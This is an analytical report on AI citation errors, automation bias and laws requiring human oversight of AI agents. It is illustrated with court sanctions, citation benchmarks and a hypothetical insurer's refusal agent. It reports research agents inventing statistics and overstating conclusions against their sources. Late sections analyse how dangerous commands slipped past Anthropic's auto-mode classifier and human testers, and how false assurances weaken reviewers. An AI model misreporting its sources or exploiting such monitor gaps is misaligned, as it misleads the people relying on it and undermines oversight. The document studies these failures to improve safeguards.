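The database had an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported that it had 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the US. Most of the US decisions involve people representing themselves, but 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 207 US decisions about lawyers from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026, so the monthly average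 has more than doubled. Some of that rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more often.

The total includes warnings and some unconfirmed allegations, so it is not a count of sanctions. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake or with an unnoticed one.

Among the penalties against US lawyers for which the database gives an amount, the median is $3,000 and the largest is just over $110,000. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court penalised the lawyers $2,500 each and imposed a six-month suspension from practising before it. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing.

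Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October. Days later, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI answer in a web search (quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, 2026).

Specialist legal tools reduce the risk of hallucination less than their buyers might hope. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

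A brief can also misstate the law while citing only real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes a Delaware brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* that attributed invented quotations to real decisions. When the other side objected, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.

That lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. The lawyer left the citation check to a junior colleague and a paralegal, then filed the brief without personally verifying the cases. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and didn't penalise the firm. A program that checked only whether each case existed would not have flagged the brief.

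### Real sources that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues measured this failure in 14 models, using 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software then paired each claim with its sources, and an AI judge compared the claim with the cited page. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
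|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the facts only 39–77% of the time. A reader who follows a link will therefore usually reach a relevant page, and may take that as confirmation without checking whether the page supports the fact.

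OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may not be better at this. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

Several choices in the method could have made the scores too low. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. When checking whether a page was on topic, it received only 5,000 characters of the page, roughly 800 words. If Onweller and colleagues shortened pages the same way for the fact test, the judge would have failed true claims whose evidence came further down.

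The software also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which the model may not have meant. It scored each source separately, so if a claim needed two sources together, both could be marked as not supporting it. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions, which is a small sample for 14 models.

The number of questions is also uncertain. The share of questions on which each model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 16.7%. These percentages don't fit 130 questions per model, so each model may have answered only 30. The study is good evidence that unsupported citations are common, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

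Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The reported average drop of about 42% is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6). In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost nearly four fifths of its score and Opus 4.6 just over a quarter. More than 90% of links still worked and led to relevant pages throughout.

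Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, where a model with many sources confuses which fact came from which source. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

Limiting the insurer's agent to two searches would be a poor solution because the agent might never look for evidence against a refusal. It would be better to split the work into narrow questions and give the agent only a few documents for each. The agent works mainly from a claim file and a policy, which should be easier than searching the open web. But Onweller and colleagues didn't test such private collections, and the results for legal research tools suggest that a curated collection doesn't prevent errors by itself.

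### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A conclusion can be broader than its sources support, even when they are real and relevant. Suppose the insurer's agent looks up research on early back scans and writes, "Scans in the first six weeks don't help patients with back pain." Most of the studies it cites found no benefit but excluded patients with leg weakness, and another study it cites found that those patients do benefit. A clinician who relied on the agent's sentence could refuse a scan to someone who needs one.

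Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". To measure it, they have a model extract a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and a second looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. Another model sorts the evidence by topic. Finally, an AI judge scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it fit the evidence:

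| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise something important, such as the scope or certainty |
| 4 | Recast it as a much narrower or mixed conclusion |
| 5 | Replace it |

The sentence about back scans would probably score 3, because it holds for most patients but its scope has to change.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 1.66 to 3.27. The largest set, with 65 questions about AI research, gave these results:

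| System | Average score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | Unknown |

In every set, under 2% of the commercial systems' conclusions received a score of 5. The systems' most common errors were omitting a condition and presenting mixed evidence as proof.

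The last column isn't a fair comparison. OpenAI's records show which pages Luna opened. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of the 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the figures for the two Claude models may understate how much they read. QUEST opened most of its pages, but a second model read them and passed on only extracts and a short summary.

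To find out whether reading helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again. In some versions, the model received the full text of the documents it had cited. In others, it received instructions to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't justify. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

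| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the overstated conclusions for both models. This makes sense, because a model can't include a condition that was missing from its input. The insurer should therefore give its agent similar instructions, and whole documents when they are short enough.

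The judge in this study was GPT-5, which comes from the same company as the two best-scoring systems. To test it, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other (58%). The first researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more.

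The first researcher and models from two other companies ranked the three sampled systems in the same order as GPT-5, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the other AI judges were harsher than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna's conclusions an average of 2.88, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Overstatement also affects much simpler tasks, such as summarising. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts, which found that the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as human-written ones. They also cite work by Tang and colleagues showing that a medical summary can mislead by leaving out which subtype of a disease a study covered.

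### Where the errors enter

Research systems often use some agents to search, others to take notes, and a coordinating agent to assemble the final report. Hirsch and colleagues used 20 questions to trace errors through three open systems of this kind. Of the citation errors in the final reports, 84.7% began with the coordinating agent in Nvidia's AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent, and 100% in TrajectoryKit. The rest of MS-Agent's citation errors began with an agent that writes chapters.

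This seems odd for AI-Q, because its note-taking agents made mistakes in 71% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled, compared with 31% for the coordinator. It is partly explained by the many notes that never reach the report. The method also works backwards from the finished text and stops at the first agent that made a mistake with the material it received. If a note-taker invents a fact and the coordinator then omits the note's citation, the method attributes the error to the coordinator. The 84.7% may therefore understate how many problems begin earlier.

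The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q coordinator's errors were missing or incomplete citations for facts in its material, and the rest were inventions. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

AI-Q's search agents made mistakes in 4% of the excerpts they took from single documents, but in 62% of the sentences they wrote to summarise several documents. This fits the idea that a model loses track of its sources as the number of sources grows. The AI judge in this study agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so small differences between agents mean little, but the gap between 4% and 62% is large.

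It also helps explain why the coordinator's citations improved when it received excerpts instead of summaries. The insurer should likewise give excerpts to the agent that writes the refusal letter, and should test the finished letter, because tests on the notes alone would miss errors introduced in writing it.

### Readers trust citations but seldom look at them

Readers could catch many of these errors by comparing claims with their sources. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI search to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccination, then rate how accurate, complete and trustworthy the answers were. Adding links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

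In the experiment, a worthless link added as much credibility as a good one. But the experiment varied only the links, not the answers, so it doesn't show that people believe false answers more readily when they have citations. The links' effect on credibility was statistically significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for healthcare or vaccines, so it may be weaker for an insurer's patients.

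Li and Aral also coloured the text to show how confident the model was. The colouring lowered trust even when it marked some passages as highly certain, so it may make people doubt correct statements as well as wrong ones.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports data on how often people look at sources. In March 2024, 303 paid participants each asked a chatbot 10 questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw relevant links, while others saw random links from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

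Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of participants never checked any. Checking meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, so the share who read a source must have been lower. Those who checked trusted the answers less, either because suspicious people check more or because what they saw made them suspicious.

The two experiments had different results on whether bad links are as persuasive as good ones, possibly because Li and Aral's invented references looked plausible, while Ding and colleagues' random addresses looked out of place to anyone who checked.

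Neither experiment tested professionals who were accountable for the result. A clinician who signs a refusal has more reason to check than somebody paid two dollars to take a survey. But the Delaware lawyer and the others in Charlotin's database also had strong reasons to check.

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 500 daily refusals rest on a conclusion that the cited source doesn't support. If reviewers check the sources for a random one in 10 refusals, they will check about five of those 50. The insurer can raise that number by showing the cited sentence and its date, instead of a link, beside the conclusion on the approval screen.

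### What automatic checks fix

Software can do part of the reading. A simple lookup nearly solves the problem of invented sources, including in law, where the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, offers free tools for comparing citations with real court records. But Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, says AI's legal mistakes also include "arguments that quietly hurt the client", which a lookup can't detect.

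Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. Rao and colleagues cite one tool that classifies citations correctly 84% of the time. Another, which looks for fabricated references, is right 97% of the time on artificial examples but 90% of the time on real ones. An insurer therefore shouldn't rely on a vendor's benchmark score.

An imperfect check can still help a great deal. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 citations, of which 300 don't support their claims. A check that catches 90% of the bad citations and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones flags 340, of which 270 (79%) are bad. Unsupported citations, unlike improper requests, are common enough that most flags are correct.

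Of the 660 citations that pass, 30 (4.5%) are still bad. If each of a letter's three key conclusions has one citation and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one conclusion lacks support falls from 66% to 13%, which is still too high for letters that nobody else reviews. The real figure could be higher, because a model that misreads a letter while writing may misread it the same way while checking.

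A support check that compares one sentence with one source also misses cases where another document limits the conclusion. The method for detecting smoothing is better at finding these, but it searches only the documents the report cites, so the insurer still needs the second search of the medical record for contrary evidence.

Seeded tests can also show whether reviewers use the evidence they receive. The insurer could add refusals citing genuine, on-topic documents that don't support the conclusion, such as a letter about physiotherapy for a knee, and count how many of these refusals the clinicians send back.

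## What laws and sector rules require

Few laws require an organisation to run seeded tests, or to measure in any other way how many errors its reviewers catch. Most require a person who can change the outcome. Some restrict who may make a request, or require software to show the basis for its conclusions. These nine rules, as they stood in early December 2026, show how much the demands differ:

| Rule | Status | Control it requires | Proof that the control works |
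|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Power to override and stop; two reviewers for some biometric matches | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no error rate |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU | Human review of decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | None specified |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Binding, with guidance in draft | Human review, before the decision or on request | Draft guidance asks for a record of each review |
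| California's SB 1120 | Binding | A clinician must make any medical refusal | Periodic review of the software's performance |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding in the US | Request filter | Periodic security evaluation |
| US exemption for clinical software | Binding condition | Something close to a citation requirement | None specified |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | Binding in US federal courts | A person checks a filing before signing it | None in advance, penalties afterwards |
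| SEC market access rule | Binding on US brokers | Request filter and action check | Annual review, certified by the chief executive |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Review gate | Regular audits of human oversight |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and some of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. This is a legal category and doesn't mean the same as a high-risk action. It covers AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for certain listed uses (Annex III), such as education, asylum and credit scoring. Annex III includes software that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance, but it doesn't clearly include software that assesses claims made to a private insurer. Article 14 might therefore not apply to the insurer's agent, even when the agent proposes to refuse a scan.

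The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as of July 27, 2026. The company that supplies a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
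- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

These powers are not the same as a review gate, because the system can act until somebody presses the stop button. The insurer's agent could refuse a claim and send the letter before anyone did. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could conclude that such an agent needs a gate, but the article contains no explicit requirement for one.

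The EU AI Act requires manual review before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches, both will accept only 9% when they judge independently, but 30% when the second person copies the first.

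EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the protection where people need it most.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published nine days earlier, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the change to delays in technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems.

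If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the rules start, the rules don't apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives private companies a bad incentive to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if the approval screen turns out to be hard to read.

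The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this places the duty on a company that controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases reviewers get, how much training they receive and whether anyone holds them accountable for the result. Tiredness, workload and the social environment can all contribute to the bias.

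Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat the duty on automation bias as mere notification. They think this would be a misreading, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. At the insurer, for example, the software supplier could put a warning about automation bias on every approval screen, but it would do little good if the insurer gave Dr Brandt 300 refusals a day to review.

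Laux and Ruschemeier also find a duty for deployers in Article 26(2) of the Act, which tells them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that reviewers can't have the necessary training and support if the deployer ignores a bias that the Act names elsewhere. This reading is plausible, though no court has to accept it.

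Enforcement would be hard under either reading. One wrong approval doesn't prove bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Recreating the working conditions in an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who might look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions.

Another difficulty is that the right answer may be unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects three of 10 women and four of 10 men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer could still reasonably judge the selection fair, so approving it wouldn't show that the reviewer had deferred to the machine.

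Seeded tests avoid much of this problem because the insurer knows which refusals it has deliberately made wrong. They work for miscounted weeks of physiotherapy, but not for disputes about what is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier write that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand it because it is so costly. They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing may cost less than they fear, at least for routine decisions, because seeded tests take little of reviewers' time.

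They also point out a gap in the Act's coverage. A provider can decide for itself that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because the system only checks an assessment a person has already completed. But the person may then change a sound assessment to match the system's output, as some radiologists did after making their own assessments first.

### GDPR Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which insurers can hardly avoid using.

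The Dutch data protection authority applied the article to Uber in August 2026. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, describes how Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently closed their accounts if their ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automation. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

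The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The word "first" implies that the review should have happened before a suspension took effect. An appeal afterwards would have come too late for a driver who had already lost a week's income.

Having a person review a decision doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22, even if the reviewer has real power to disagree. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it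 is less certain how the ruling applies when the reviewer works inside the same company. But an insurer whose clinicians almost never reject the agent's proposals should expect to be asked whether those proposals are themselves automated decisions.

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing article remains binding until the EU adopts a new one.

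### When is human involvement meaningful?

The UK has already loosened its version. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A–22D replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026, and that the UK now generally permits automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as letting people ask for human intervention or contest the result. Tighter limits remain for health data, so the change gives the insurer less freedom than it gives an online shop.

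Under the new UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must also come before the decision affects the person. Designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

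In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful. The involvement of a doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds, as a former Cigna employee described, would clearly not be.

Spot checks also fail, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. If the insurer reviewed one in 10 of its 500 daily refusals, the other 450 would still be solely automated. The evidence on fatigue favours sending fewer cases to people, but the insurer has to review every refusal. To ease the load, it can remove other work from the same reviewers, hire more of them, or improve the agent so that it proposes fewer refusals.

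The ICO comes closer than the other regulators to asking for proof of performance. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, it expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, record when and why they override the AI, and set target accuracy rates when testing the system. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to see whether their review is meaningful. This resembles a seeded test, but the ICO lists it only as an option and sets no pass mark.

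In an assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance may change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The law firm Edwin Coe says a statutory code of practice is due to follow.

### Health insurance and clinical software in the US

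California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, fits the back-scan claim almost exactly. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

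Dr Brandt would therefore have to consider the hospital's request and Alvarez's physiotherapy record, not just the agent's summary. The restriction applies to refusals, delays and changes, so the insurer could still let software approve claims. This sensibly saves reviewers' time, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient without a scan. The law also opens the software to inspection and requires periodic reviews of its performance, but it doesn't require the insurer to measure how many wrong refusals its clinicians sign.

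Request filters have an older legal basis in HIPAA's Security Rule. It requires insurers and healthcare providers to give access to electronic health records only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. An agent is a software program, so an insurer that gives its agent an account with access to every file needs to justify that access.

The rule closest to a citation requirement concerns medical software, some of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. A program that recommends a back scan could meet this condition by showing the guideline and the patient's symptoms, but one that shows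 only a risk score would probably fail.

Software that fails the condition can come under FDA regulation, but failing it doesn't make the software illegal. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the mammography tools in the automation-bias studies. The condition concerns what a clinician is able to review, so it doesn't require evidence that clinicians open the sources, even though most readers of AI answers don't.

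### Court filings and stock trades

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots, applies to fabricated citations in US federal courts. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up hasn't made a reasonable inquiry, whether a person or an AI system invented it.

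In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person would check anything it drafted against a conventional legal source. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate but dropped it in 2024, noting that lawyers already had to check their filings. A certificate may remind lawyers to check, but they can still sign it without reading the cases they cite.

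Stock trading happens too fast for a person to approve each order, so the market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, relies on software. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Only authorised people and accounts may trade. The broker must generally keep these checks under its own direct control, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

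The losses at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, show why the checks have to be automatic. In August 2012, faulty software at the firm sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year for inadequate safeguards, in its first case under the rule. The insurer's payment agent poses the same problem on a smaller scale, and a hard limit on total payments per hour would work even when no reviewer is watching.

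### Guidance written for agents

Most of these rules apply to agents only because they apply to software or decisions in general. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published non-binding guidance specifically for agents. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one. It also warns about automation bias and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

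The Singapore Consensus isn't law either. In a companion report on agents, Bengio and colleagues set out 10 principles, including human oversight, the ability to interrupt an agent, and "least privilege" (giving an agent no more access than its task needs). They write that practices are much more mature for some principles than for others, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

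None of this guidance sets an error rate for an agent's actions, and neither do China's refusal limits for public AI services.

### Who answers for a bad decision?

A reviewer whose name is on a decision may take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention but also faulted Uber for doing too little about operators who stop paying attention when the car drives itself.

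Ben Green takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that people mostly can't do the oversight such policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the agencies that chose them. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system. The low catch rates in Anthropic's trial and the mammography experiments support the claim that people mostly can't do this oversight, although neither tested government officials.

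Removing the reviewer would still leave the affected person worse off. If Dr Brandt's name is on the refusal, Alvarez knows whom to ask and can point to the two missing physiotherapy sessions. A regulator or court can question Dr Brandt about what was on the screen and how long the review took. The patients suing Cigna could likewise point to their health plan's promise that a medical director would decide, which gave them more to enforce than a promise of only "a decision" would have.

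The objection and the reply are compatible, because the person who explains a decision doesn't have to be the one liable for its mistakes. The AI Act's fines apply to the companies and public bodies that supply or use a system, not to their individual reviewers. The ICO takes a similar view of UK privacy law, warning that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Under Rule 11, a law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers.

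The reviewer's share of the blame should depend on the conditions of the review. If the insurer gave Dr Brandt two minutes and a screen that showed "R2", the insurer should answer for the wrong refusal, but if the screen listed both missing sessions and Dr Brandt had time to read it, Dr Brandt shares the responsibility. The gate's log therefore needs to record the screen as the reviewer saw it and the day's caseload, because a log with only a name and the word "approved" would make every failure look like the reviewer's fault.

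## Using the three controls together

Dr Brandt isn't the only check on a refusal, and an insurer may hope that several imperfect checks add up to a good one. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of a person who identifies a suspect component 70% of the time. An equally skilled colleague working completely independently would find 70% of what the first person missed, bringing the total to 91%. A third such inspector would bring it to 97.3%.

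This works only if each new inspector is as likely to find a fault the others missed as any other fault. If they all miss the same subtle faults, extra inspectors will catch few more.

### What people added to auto mode

Anthropic's trial with paid testers allows a test of this assumption, because Anthropic published how often auto mode and the testers disagreed about the same dangerous commands. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

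| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have blocked 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers stopped 13.6% of all the commands. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, bringing the combined catch rate to 90.5%. They caught only six (5.2%), and chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall. The most likely explanation is that the commands that got past the classifier also looked harmless to people. But even if the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have added only 1.5 percentage points to auto mode's catch rate, because testers stopped so few commands overall.

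The rule for combining the two decisions matters far more. If approval from either the tester or the classifier had been enough, only the 137 commands that both stopped (13%) would have stayed blocked. An insurer that lets staff override every automatic block uses this weaker rule. Its staff would probably do better than the testers, who weren't told when the classifier had blocked a command.

These figures don't predict how other systems would perform. The testers saw every prompt, most of them routine, rather than a short list of hard cases. People with a short list might read each case more carefully, or they might assume that the filter had already caught anything serious. Six commands is also a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The table includes only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work a second approval would delay.

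### How one check can weaken another

A reviewer may search less carefully after learning that something else has checked the case. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023, *Lean back or lean in?*) tested this with 42 students who looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. The students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

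Both groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at about as much of it, so the difference would not have appeared in a log of review times.

Despite the loss of attention, the robot and student together did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if the students left those marks in place, each pair found about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for students who worked alone. The loss of attention roughly doubled the number of defects each pair missed, from 0.8 to 1.7.

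Hiding the earlier result may avoid the problem. In one of Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched noisy images for a rare letter without seeing their partner's marks. Solo searchers found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that two independent solo searchers would find.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. But solo searchers spent 7.6 seconds, so the first inspectors may have worked harder because someone would see their results. When the marks stopped, the second inspectors found fewer letters than the first, but that difference could be due to chance.

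Automatic checks can weaken one another too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present. These notes cut the share of real flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

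Telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step and showing the model which notes were wrong worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been due to chance.

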